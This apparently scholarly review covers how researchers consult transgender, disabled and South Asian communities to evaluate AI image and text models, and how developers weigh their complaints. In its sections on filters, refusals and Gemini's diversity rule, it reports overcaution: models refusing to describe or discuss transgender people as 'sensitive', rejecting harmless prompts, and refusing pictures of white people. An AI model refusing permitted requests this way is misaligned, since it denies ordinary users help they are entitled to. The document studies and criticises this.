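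South Asian participants had mixed hopes too. One thought that image generators could draw attention to folk art that few people would otherwise notice. But when a model failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, another participant warned against fixing the problem too eagerly, because easy imitations could push the people who practise the craft further into obscurity. A researcher who only counted the failed print as an error would have missed this concern. A third participant wondered whether it might be "better to just opt out", because existing media was too skewed for a model ever to represent people fairly.

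Four interviews are too few to show how common these hopes are among transgender and nonbinary people. None of the interviewees was a transgender woman, although prompts about transgender women had produced some of the worst images in the audit. The researchers recommend further work on transgender women's experiences.

### Who asks, and who writes the prompts

Interviewers who share an identity with participants can still differ from them in other ways. Eddie Ungless belongs to the community but is white and Western, which, according to the 2023 study, may have limited what some interviewees felt comfortable discussing. In the chatbot study, the main moderator was not disabled, although she was an experienced accessibility researcher and some of her colleagues were disabled. She also did the initial coding of the transcripts, labeling each passage by theme.

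Participants may explain themselves more fully to a non-disabled moderator, because they can't assume she knows what they mean, but they may also be more polite. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the participants were criticising Google's chatbot, so some of their reluctance to call it offensive might have been courtesy. The study can't settle this, but a second set of groups with a disabled moderator could. In 2026, Thieme and colleagues went further by having disability organisations consult their own members.

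The choice of prompts affects which problems participants can find. Ghosh and colleagues used the same wording for every nationality, which made the images easy to compare. But that wording restricted the study to front-facing portraits, so participants could not have found the wrong script on Language Day or the missing Dalit dances. Gadiraju and colleagues left the disability unspecified in their opening prompts, which revealed the chatbot's tendency to default to wheelchairs. Participants could then change the wording to check whether this tendency persisted.

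Qadri and colleagues relied on participants for ideas but wrote the final prompts and chose the images themselves, so they call their study "community-centered" rather than participatory. *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025) gave participants more control. Its 21 participants, who had a range of disabilities, health conditions and access needs, wrote and edited their own prompts, choosing the language and topics. The study identified harms in which disability or health combined with race and class. Researchers with a fixed list of disabilities could easily overlook such combinations, since a prompt for "a blind person" doesn't mention race or class.

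Prompts written by participants are harder to compare because each person may ask for something different, but they resemble everyday use more closely. A sensible compromise would be to give everyone one or two identical prompts and let them write the rest, which is close to what the chatbot groups did.

### Distress and access

Showing people how a model portrays them may upset them. Gadiraju and colleagues paid $450 for about three hours, partly because participants might see distressing content, and worded the opening prompts to avoid eliciting offensive replies. Even so, a wheelchair user who had heard several stories misrepresenting people like them said it was "becoming too brutal for me".

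Qadri and colleagues generated the images before the sessions, partly for safety, since this let them see every picture before participants did. But a participant who suspected a pattern couldn't try another prompt on the spot.

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's safety filter distressed some participants by replacing images it classified as too sexual with black squares. Three women, from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela, noticed the squares among the images for their countries and asked what they were. All three were angry at the answer, and angrier when they learned that only a handful of prompts produced black squares. For "woman from Venezuela", 8 of the 50 images were black, and some of the others showed women without clothes. The Venezuelan participant spent the first few minutes of the ranking task "too mad to talk".

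The interviewers could have explained the squares before showing the images and offered to skip that set. Participants who are warned may see more of the pictures as sexualised because they expect them to be. But shock also biases a participant's judgement, and an interviewer can at least ask afterwards whether the warning affected what the person noticed.

Access needs also affect how focus groups are run. The chatbot study included 20 blind people and 13 with low vision (some people chose more than one category). One group had two sign language interpreters, and two others had someone to help with a language barrier or with speech that was hard to understand. Groups of about three people made this support easier to manage. Software can read a chatbot's text replies aloud, so blind participants can judge the same words as everyone else.

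Pictures are harder to use with blind participants, who have to rely on a description whose writer decides what to mention. Participants in the chatbot study objected when the model gave a blind character a "stick" or "cane" instead of a white cane. If someone describing a picture used the same loose wording, a blind participant couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the image or the description. Researchers can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which details to describe and letting participants ask about anything else. They can also record the description with the answer, so later readers know what the participant was judging.

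### People who stay quiet in a group

Group discussions are useful because participants can remind each other of things they would not have thought of alone. But someone whose view differs from the rest may keep it to themselves. Gadiraju and colleagues kept their groups small partly to prevent groupthink, in which people drift towards agreement. Each participant led at least one conversation with the chatbot, so nobody could simply watch.

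The South Asian groups were larger, with seven to nine people, and the researchers usually split them into two rooms for the main activities. Participants could speak, type in the chat, comment on slides or post anonymously on a shared whiteboard. Several of the sharpest comments in the paper were anonymous, including one that India should not stand in for all of South Asia.

Separating the groups by country probably made that criticism easier. Qadri and colleagues were aware of the political tension between the three countries and wanted each group to focus on the culture it knew. If Indians had outnumbered them in the room, some Bangladeshi participants might have hesitated to complain about India's dominance. But the separation also meant that the Indian participants never had to respond to the complaint.

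The groups were divided by nationality but not by caste, so members of an oppressed caste were placed with other Indians, who had not noticed the same problems in the images. If the researchers had asked each group to vote, the others might well have approved the pictures of Dalit life. The paper instead reports the criticism at length, although much of it comes from one Dalit academic. This approach suits the study because its aim is to find failures rather than measure how common they are.

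In the chatbot study, the recruitment company sometimes put three blind or three deaf people in the same group, partly so that they could share captions or interpreters. Participants could then discuss familiar problems without explaining them first. But Gadiraju and colleagues point out that mixed groups might have revealed conflicts between the needs of people with different disabilities.

One-to-one interviews avoid pressure from other participants but can leave one person speaking for a whole country. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed no more than two people per country and refused to treat their comments as representative, because they did not want to make anyone a "perfect spokesperson" for a culture. Gadiraju and colleagues combined group and individual formats by following each focus group with an individual survey, so that participants could add in private anything they had not wanted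 to say in front of the others.

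## From workshop discussion to a ranked list of harms

Interviews and group discussions produce hours of talk that developers can do little with until someone turns it into a list. In 2025 Ungless and colleagues did this with five three-hour online workshops, where 20 transgender and nonbinary experts worked in groups of about four. Each workshop produced its own classification of harms, and the researchers merged the five into one.

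The researchers kept the groups small so that experts would feel less intimidated and have time to develop their points. They grouped the experts largely by availability, but no group had only one person of colour, because the researchers worried that white participants might drown that person out. Sessions opened with ground rules about mutual respect, sharing time and privacy. Participants had a five-minute break every half hour, with a longer one in the middle, and could step away when they needed to.

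### Behaviours first, then consequences

The experts began by naming things a language model might do that would hurt the trans community. They could write on a shared digital whiteboard or tell the researchers what to add. Nearly all told the researchers, so the researchers probably chose much of the wording on the board.

They then worked out what each behaviour might lead to, first for the user and people close to them, and later for the whole community. Bad medical advice, for example, could injure one person and later spread through the media. This step showed why some behaviours matter more than they seem to. If a model responds as if transgender people are thin, it may recommend brands that don't make chest-flattening binders in larger sizes. One expert feared that people would turn to a model instead of trans elders, and that the community would lose its oral history.

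Next, the experts voted on priorities and said what would make the list useful to them. Finally, they discussed hard cases, such as how often stories about transgender characters should mention hardship. One expert thought the community's problems were important but also wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying". Another suggested that a model should settle a character's appearance with the user instead of defaulting to someone thin, white and androgynous.

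The researchers had put examples of harmful behaviour on the whiteboard before the discussion started. The examples presumably came from the list they had already compiled from earlier research, their own trials of Gemini and ChatGPT, posts on a transgender forum, real chatbot conversations and the survey. Examples help people get started, but make it harder to interpret agreement between groups.

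For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) divided 16 queer people at an AI conference into four groups and gave each group a different kind of system to examine, such as a mental health chatbot. All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. But every group had used the same worksheet, with questions about each stage of development, including whose data the system used. The researchers acknowledge that the worksheet may have produced some of the agreement.

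The worksheet also sorted harms under four headings borrowed from research on children's safety online: content, conduct, contact and contract. "Contract" covers the terms on which people use a system or work on it, and participants raised unreadable privacy policies and badly paid annotators. Ungless and colleagues, by contrast, told their experts to concentrate on what models write. Some survey respondents had mentioned privacy, lost jobs and environmental damage, but the finished list leaves these out. The researchers warn that developers who rely on the list could overlook these harms.

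### Coding what people write and say

Researchers usually turn free-text answers into a list by coding them. They can take their labels from theory before reading the answers (deductive coding) or create them from what they find (inductive coding). Ungless and colleagues did both with the harm scenarios that people wrote for their 2023 survey. They looked for representational and allocative harms and for particular uses of image generators, and added codes for ideas that respondents raised. One researcher drew up 17 codes, and a second applied them to the same answers. The two refined the codes through discussion and reported a final agreement of 0.74 (Cohen's kappa).

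Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two coders read 100 excerpts and decide whether each one mentions deliberate abuse. Each applies the code to 30 excerpts. Both apply it to 24 and neither applies it to 64, so they agree on 88. If each had picked 30 excerpts at random, both would be expected to apply the code to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the excerpts, and neither to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71.

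The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. Suppose two coders each apply a code to six of 100 excerpts, but never to the same one. Their raw agreement is still 88%, because neither applied the code to the other 88 excerpts. Chance agreement is about 89%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The kappa of 0.74 from 2023 is slightly higher than the 0.71 in the first example, and both are substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb. But the coders reached it after discussing their differences, so someone new to the codes might not agree as closely. It is also a single figure for 17 codes and at most 33 written scenarios, so agreement on a rare code could have been much lower. Two researchers with the same assumptions can also misread an answer in the same way, which counts as agreement because kappa compares the coders with each other, not with what the respondent meant.

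A low kappa isn't always a sign of careless work. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with lived experience of disability judged whether language models' replies were harmful. Their average kappa was 0.31, but only 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity. The researchers found that the four disagreed most where community norms are most contested. If the four had talked until they agreed, kappa would have risen, but the record of a real difference of opinion might have been lost.

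Some researchers now use language models to code qualitative data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a classification of AI harms built this way from Reddit comments. The researchers point out that human coders can examine how their own background affects their reading, but such reflection can't reveal the biases a model has absorbed from its training data. As a check, they had people annotate material at every stage. Such checks would be especially important for comments about a group that models tend to misrepresent.

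### Fitting five lists into borrowed categories

Ungless and colleagues merged the five workshop lists using the main categories from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks. They wanted their terms to match those of other research. For the subcategories, they drew on the themes that experts had identified in the consequences.

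| Category | Meaning in the review | Subcategories in the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Portrayals that reinforce unjust social hierarchies | Demeaning; erasing; stereotyping; reductive gender categories; centring cisgender perspectives |
| Allocative | Unfair distribution of resources and opportunities | Limited access to services; financial or material harm |
| Quality of service | Systems that work worse for some groups | Poor answers on transgender and nonbinary topics; failure to handle the community's language; failures outside English |
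| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people or communities | Risks to physical safety; risks to mental wellbeing |
| Social system | Large-scale damage to society | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms |

More than half of the harmful behaviours on the finished list are representational. The list uses categories from the review and adds subcategories based on the experts' concerns. One of these, "centring cisgender perspectives", covers text written for a reader assumed to be cisgender, such as stories that present a transgender person as an inspiration to others.

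The list includes criticism of models for treating Western ideas about gender as universal, but its categories come from work by Shelby and colleagues that drew mainly on academic research, most of it with a Eurocentric outlook. They acknowledge that they missed advocacy by communities themselves. When several terms overlapped, they generally kept the one that researchers cited most. They also warn that a ready-made classification can limit people's imagination.

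The categories also vary in breadth. Shelby and colleagues built each of the first three in the table from 10 to 14 initial codes, but they built the interpersonal category from 66 and the social category from 68. A harm that doesn't fit the first three will probably fit one of these two.

Some harms fit several categories, but each behaviour could have only one main category. One expert called deadnaming, the use of a transgender person's former name, a way of spreading misinformation, and another said that it could lead to someone missing a promotion, losing a job or being unsafe. Ungless and colleagues classed it as a risk to mental wellbeing, which is a type of interpersonal harm. They classed a model's failure to keep up with changed names as an information harm, although an expert had described the two problems as "two sides of the same coin".

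The share of representational harms therefore depends partly on how the researchers sorted the list. For example, they put portraying community members as all alike under cultural harms, but it could easily have counted as representational. Researchers have no shared standard for what counts as a representational harm. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), studies of generative AI often include poor quality of service. Kim and colleagues do so in their disability benchmark, where 81 of 175 test prompts (46%) target representational harms. If the prompts about allocation and quality of service weren't counted as representational, the figure would be 69 (39%).

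Ungless and colleagues knew that their own beliefs could replace the experts' during the merging, so they kept returning to the transcripts and the five original lists. They published quotations alongside many of the behaviours, which lets readers check some of the decisions. A few entries rest mainly on the researchers' own trials. Under "nonsensical responses", for example, they describe how they asked a model to explain "transgender" to a five-year-old and got back an instruction to imagine feeling like a toy car. The researchers do not report having a second team merge the same five lists independently, which would have shown how much the result depended on who did the merging.

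### Voting on priorities

The experts also voted on which behaviours developers should tackle first. Each chose three, according to the main text, though the appendix describes a vote for the behaviour that worried them most. The researchers used the number of votes to give each behaviour a low, medium or high priority. They then drew four themes from the 13 behaviours with the highest priority, in no particular order. (These aren't the same 13 that the survey added to the list.) Developers should:

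- make sure that a model contradicts harmful input from users;
- include transgender and nonbinary people who are not white or Western, and who are diverse in other ways;
- prevent misinformation, especially unsafe medical advice;
- prevent the political use of transgender identities as a weapon, which includes repeating propaganda, treating these identities as an illness and presenting the community's rights as a debate.

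Twenty people with three votes each could cast at most 60 votes, so a few votes could move a behaviour from one priority level to another. The experts also voted before the researchers had merged the lists. If each group voted only on its own list, a behaviour that came up in all five workshops could receive votes from 20 people, while one that came up in a single workshop could receive votes from about four. A harm that only one group thought of would then have had little chance of a high priority, even if it was just as serious.

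The way researchers divide up a list also affects the count. Suppose six experts care most about models getting names wrong, but three vote for deadnaming and three for the failure to keep up with changed names. If the researchers had treated these as one behaviour, it would have six votes and might rank much higher.

Even a clear priority can conflict with another item on the list. Under the first theme, models should contradict harmful language, but the list also includes the harm of failing to recognise when someone has reclaimed a slur. The votes don't show how much of one harm the experts would accept to prevent the other.

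### One harm from complaint to test

One survey response illustrates these steps. The respondent had seen language models discuss transgender people as "a topic that is up for debate", and objected that this makes anti-trans views seem reasonable just because they aren't the crudest ones. The researchers labelled the complaint "both-sides-ism" and added it to their list of harms. In the finished list, they renamed it "posing transness as a debate" and placed it among the political and civic harms in the social system category. They then included it in the fourth priority theme.

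The researchers could also have classified it as demeaning, which is a representational harm. The choice affects what a developer looks for. Someone checking for demeaning output would ask whether a single reply is disrespectful, while someone worried about political harm might ask how thousands of similar replies affect public opinion.

Ungless and colleagues tested five language models for seven behaviours, all of them representational. Among these, descriptions of body size and race relate directly to the second priority theme, and a focus on gender transition is related to treating transgender identities as an illness. But the trial did not check whether models contradict harmful input or avoid medical misinformation, so its results provide little evidence about the harms that the experts most wanted developers to address.

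Testing for "debate" would also require a more exact definition. On disputed topics, survey respondents most often wanted a model to present both sides and support the pro-transgender one. A test that penalised every mention of an opposing view would fail the replies these respondents wanted. A better test would have to distinguish between describing a view and treating it as equally reasonable. It might also need different rules for questions about whether transgender people exist and questions about policy, such as who competes in which sports category.

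### Letting participants check the list

In member checking, researchers show participants the finished analysis and ask whether it reflects what they meant. Ungless and colleagues don't report doing this with the merged list. One expert called the taxonomy "an incredible point of departure" and wanted it to stay open to change, but the workshops took place before the researchers merged the five versions. Most of the researchers are transgender or nonbinary, which probably helped them avoid some misreadings. They still can't know whether the expert who linked the two problems with names would have accepted separate categories for them.

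Kim and colleagues gave participants more control over the categories. They started with five one-hour workshops with more than 100 disabled people rather than an existing classification, while disabled contributors and specialists in provoking failures tried out several models. The list was then refined to 12 categories in five further working sessions. Disabled contributors could effectively veto any category they didn't recognise as a meaningful harm, however easy it was to measure.

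A category also had to be observable in what models produced, so contributors could remove a harm from the list but couldn't keep one that the team had been unable to find. The workshop participants all came through a disability employee network, so people without jobs were presumably missing. Kim and colleagues also kept no record of what each person said in the workshops. This protects participants' privacy, but readers can't trace a category back to a person's words the way they can with the complaint about "debate".

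## Where communities and developers disagree

A developer can accept that a community's list of harms is sincere and still decide not to act on parts of it. The developer may know something the community doesn't, such as how many abusive requests a model receives. Or the two may want different things, and the developer also has to answer to other users and governments.

### Filters and refusals

In their 2023 audit of image models, Ungless and colleagues encountered developers' filters on both prompts and outputs. DALL·E 2 accepted requests for a portrait of a smiling "man", "woman" or "person" stroking their dog on a couch, but rejected several versions that called the person "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender". The researchers suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" next to a word about trans status.

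Stable Diffusion's filter replaced pictures with black squares even for harmless prompts such as "Transgender man at a corporate event", and did so most often for prompts containing the word "transgender". The prompt's wording can't have been the only trigger, because one prompt could produce three pictures and one black square. Yet the filter also let through graphic images of genitalia.

The blocking of transgender people's pictures and the display of unwanted pornography may have the same origin. A model that has learned about transgender people partly from pornography will sometimes produce sexual pictures of them from harmless prompts. A filter that catches these pictures will block transgender people more often than others, and any it misses will reach users. A stricter filter would let through less pornography but block more pictures of transgender people, so reducing both problems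 would take a better model.

Transgender and nonbinary people objected to refusals mainly because a refusal implies that they are a taboo subject. While preparing the 2025 survey, Ungless and colleagues tried an app that would not describe a character because of "sensitive topics like gender identity", although it readily described apparently cisgender characters. When they used a slur to ask a model about transgender people, it replied that it was "not comfortable discussing transgender people", without giving any information or objecting to the slur. One respondent feared that outsiders could use overcautious safeguards to "censor" the community.

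Developers can point to the requests they receive. By the rough count mentioned earlier, about 20% of the relevant prompts in the WildChat logs were malicious or sexually explicit. One user wanted an insult about transgender Mexicans, and another presented a sexual role-play as a hypnosis script. But among the same prompts, one user asked whether Sitges, a Spanish resort, was safe for a transgender person, and another wanted guidelines on caring for transgender patients with catheters.

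Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts containing the word "transgender", and 200 of them are abusive. A filter that blocked every prompt with that word would stop all 200 but also refuse 800 ordinary requests. A much better filter might catch 90% of the abusive prompts and wrongly block 10% of the rest. It would stop 180 abusive prompts and refuse 80 harmless ones, so about three in ten refusals would still go to people who had done nothing wrong. A developer could reasonably call this a good filter, but those 80 users would see only that their requests were refused.

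The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the community doesn't want a model to answer everything. One respondent worried that people would ask how to "clock" a closeted trans woman (recognise her as transgender). Most respondents also accepted refusals when it was unclear why a user had used a slur, but they objected to refusals triggered by an identity word alone. The workshop experts preferred a model that explains where a slur comes from and whom it targets, which a vague refusal doesn't do. But this approach requires the model to recognise what the user meant, and even annotators from the same community often disagree about that.

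### Diversity added by rule

In February 2024, Google launched a feature for making pictures of people in its Gemini app, then paused it about three weeks later. Google had tried to widen the narrow range of people shown by default, but Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app apparently refused to show white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*.

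In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly classified as sensitive.

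The original aim was reasonable. Without correction, the image models that Qadri and colleagues tested often showed white children eating street food in Varanasi. Most respondents to the 2025 survey also wanted transgender and nonbinary people to appear in proportion to their share of the population when a user hadn't asked for them. A rule that varies the people shown when a prompt doesn't specify them is an easy way to get closer to that, since it doesn't require new training images.

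The critics were right about the result, though. A user who asks for a German soldier of 1943 wants a historically accurate picture, and the rule produced an inaccurate one. The refusals were also unfair in much the same way as those transgender users complained about. Anyone who objects when a model treats "transgender" as a sensitive word should, for consistency, also object when it treats "white" as one. Raghavan accepts that a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

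The episode isn't evidence against asking communities what they want. Raghavan doesn't mention consulting any group about the rule, and South Asian focus groups had already made a similar distinction in 2023, between historical figures and ordinary families. Still, consultation might not have caught the error. The 2025 survey question about how often to include transgender and nonbinary people used video game characters as its example, and a respondent who wanted games to match those groups' share of the population could easily have forgotten about historical scenes.

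### Rules about political neutrality

On disputed topics such as bathrooms and sport, respondents to the 2025 survey most often wanted a model to present both sides and endorse the pro-transgender one. The models of the time didn't follow a single line. When Ungless and colleagues asked the Gemini and ChatGPT apps whether "TERFs" should be allowed in women's bathrooms, one replied that this was a complex and sensitive issue with a range of perspectives. (The acronym stands for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist", and both apps took it to mean a kind of transgender person.)

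In the WildChat logs, models typically took the pro-transgender side. One user asked whether it was prejudice for a parent not to want their children exposed to "transgender ideology". The model replied that such exposure can help children develop empathy, and the user swore at it.

A person can support neutrality without thinking the survey respondents are wrong. A company that sells one model to people who disagree has no mandate to settle their arguments, and users who notice a slant may also stop trusting the model on facts. If developers are free to endorse one side, they are also free to endorse the other, so a neutrality rule would protect transgender users from the "right wing" model that one survey respondent feared.

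It is hard to decide which questions a model should treat as open. Few people expect it to be neutral about whether vaccines contain microchips. Another respondent thought that AI should usually be neutral, but that the anti-transgender side was "very misinformed" and a model should correct it. Whether that side is misinformed is a factual question, and a developer can check its statements one at a time, such as those about how many people regret a treatment. But who should compete in which sports category depends partly on evidence about performance and partly on what people consider fair, which evidence can't settle.

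US federal policy has taken the side of neutrality, at least in name. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, put it into practice that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy:

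- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output, unless the user prompts for them or can readily find them.

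The order takes a position on what counts as ideology. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, also titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), it calls diversity, equity and inclusion "pervasive and destructive" and includes "transgenderism" among the concepts it targets. As examples of bias, the White House cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and another that told a user not to misgender anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A government has good reason not to buy a model with either fault. But transgender respondents who want models to avoid misgendering haven't asked for this to take priority over human lives, so the second example doesn't count against their preference.

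It is unclear whether a federal agency could buy a model that answers as most respondents wished. Training the model to endorse trans women's inclusion in women's sport by default would probably count as an ideological judgement. The truth-seeking principle would seem to require the model to correct a false statistic when giving a balanced answer. The model could also give the best argument for inclusion to a user who asked for it, because the neutrality principle allows judgements that the user prompts. Respondents would lose the unprompted endorsement, and the survey didn't cover whether they would be satisfied with accurate facts and no endorsement.

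Agencies had until March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies. OMB tells them to request documents such as a vendor's acceptable use policy. They may also ask for more, such as the instructions a vendor gives its model or the results of its bias tests. The requirement covers LLMs, and agencies need only draw on it "where practicable" when they buy image generators. In a March Lawfare article, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

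Government agencies were still adopting the rules in late 2026. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA nonetheless issued a clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

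These federal rules don't govern what a company sells to the public. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate private products, and OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it. A developer could sell a neutral configuration to agencies and a different one to everyone else. But maintaining two versions costs money, so some developers may apply the federal rules to all their customers.

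### Different people judging the same material

These disputes assume that communities and developers see different things in the same output. Three studies tested this by comparing judgements directly.

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit. They classed 175 as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 as not ableist. Then 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people in the United States each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on ten-point scales. Four LLMs rated all 200 comments on both scales. Three toxicity classifiers, programs that websites use to detect abusive posts, scored them for toxicity only. The table gives the average scores.

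| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Three classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

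(The text of the paper gives the classifiers an average of 2.46, which doesn't match its own table. Either way they scored far below the disabled raters.)

The largest gaps involved comments that sounded kind. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in four LLMs tested on prejudice against autistic people. The models recognised language about autism but often missed that a remark was offensive, apparently because they relied on keywords, while human annotators considered the context and who was speaking.

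Models also overestimated ableism. One comment pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment's ableism at 1.33, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A moderation system that used the models' scores could remove a post by someone objecting to abuse.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Phutane and colleagues gave human raters definitions of toxicity and ableism but gave the LLMs none, so part of the gap may come from the instructions. They also found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people called something ableist, which makes high scores from disabled raters less surprising. A model that gives low scores on average may still rank comments well. Two of the classifiers ranked comments more like the disabled raters did (correlations of 0.56 and 0.57) than any of the LLMs (0.36 to 0.51), although it isn't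 clear that both sets of figures cover the same comments. If they do, a website could fix some of the problem by lowering the score at which its classifier acts on a comment.

Disabled people sometimes judged comments less harshly than the models did. One commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair, and Gemini's response described the comment as "extremely malicious". A disabled participant thought that people who say this probably don't realise that someone may need a wheelchair permanently. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations and often found them generic, clinical or judgemental. They wanted explanations that would teach the commenter something.

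Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) gathered over 65,000 image annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia for *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. The images were real photographs or the output of two image generators, and showed six everyday objects, such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. One person in each region judged each image, marking which regions the object and its background could have come from.

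People were better than outsiders at recognising real photographs from their own region, especially ordinary ones without distinctive features. When judging generated images, outsiders were more likely than locals to accept stereotypes, such as considering rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure typical of Africa or Southeast Asia, or a plate of meat and potatoes typical of Europe. One annotator in Southeast Asia identified European backgrounds by whether the place looked "classy or elegant". A developer who relied on outside annotators could therefore reward a model for producing stereotypes.

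The study defines "insider" loosely. Someone in Nairobi counted as an insider for the whole of Africa, and annotators sometimes failed to recognise cooking pots in photographs taken by people in their own region. Each region had only 15 to 25 annotators, so a few individuals could have strongly influenced the results. Hall and colleagues recommend using annotators from both inside and outside a region, because an image that outsiders find typical and locals don't is probably a stereotype.

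Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, compared safety filters with guidelines for two communities, blind and low-vision people and people with dwarfism. They took 400 prompts that members of each community had written about everyday life and ran them on three recent image generators, producing 1,200 images per community. Two leading safety filters rated every image safe, but disability experts found that 32.2% of the images for blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism broke the community's guidelines. Some showed blind people wearing blindfolds, and others gave women or children with dwarfism beards.

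The filters' makers built them to find violence, sexual content and the like, so missing a badly drawn Braille device doesn't mean they failed at their task. The result shows that "safe" in a developer's report may leave out most of what a community would complain about. Filters and general-purpose models that were given the guidelines but no examples to learn from generally did worse than random guessing.

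Five experts, all researchers with long-standing ties to the communities, labelled the images. Xu and colleagues chose them instead of community members to spare members from seeing offensive pictures. Two advocacy organisations had helped check and refine the guidelines. On a sample of 100 images, the experts agreed almost perfectly about dwarfism (a kappa of 0.97) but less well about blindness (0.65).

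### What practitioners need

Even a developer who accepts a community's judgement may not be able to use it. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on LLMs. Most worked for large technology companies or AI startups. They knew of many public datasets and tests for representational harm, but at most two of the 12 used any given one.

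Developers cared most about whether a test measured what it claimed to and whether it suited their product. One had examined a dataset for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for workplace software, and tests written for ordinary chat didn't fit. Half of the developers distrusted public tests because the answers might have been in a model's training data.

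Developers also needed results they could interpret and act on. One asked of a test score, "when will this number become problematic?" Several gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix. This is understandable when time is short, but it may mean that developers measure the harms that are easiest to fix. A community might care most about a harm that is harder to fix, such as stories that treat its members as all alike.

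Practitioners also faced obstacles unrelated to the quality of a test. Security rules stopped one from sending customers' data to outside tools, and licences prevented another from using certain datasets. Some said their employers gave them less reason to work on representational harms than on other problems, such as a product working badly for some groups.

One practitioner's employer preferred short checklists, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". A community organisation could supply such a checklist for pointwise harms, for example 30 prompts about Braille devices and white canes, each with a description of a correct picture. But it couldn't detect a distributional harm such as the near absence of fat transgender characters.

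These needs may not be typical. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers to ask for an interview and got one, so they found most of their 12 interviewees through personal contacts and similar routes. People who had struggled with public tests may have been more eager to talk. The interviews took place in 2024.

### When a group's preference should prevail

Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, described earlier, helps settle whose judgement should count, but a single complaint often mixes several kinds of claim. Suppose a blind woman sees a generated picture of a blind office worker wearing a blindfold. She might say that blind people don't wear blindfolds to work, that the picture humiliates her, and that she would rather see blind people in senior jobs. The first is a factual claim, the second is a report of hurt, and the third is a wish.

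Members of a group usually know more about the facts of their own lives than a developer does, so the developer should start by assuming they are right. But other people can check these claims, and insiders are sometimes wrong about their own group, as the Kenyan organisation was about blind farmers. Members also don't know everything that concerns their group just because they belong to it. A transgender person knows what it is like to be refused treatment, but needs the same medical studies as anyone else to know how well the treatment works on average.

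People are the best authority on whether a picture hurt them, and it would be odd for a developer to tell them it didn't. But their hurt alone doesn't settle what the developer should do, because the alternative may hurt other people. Some disabled people would find it insulting if every picture included a wheelchair, and others feel erased when none does. White users who couldn't get a picture of a white person also had a complaint.

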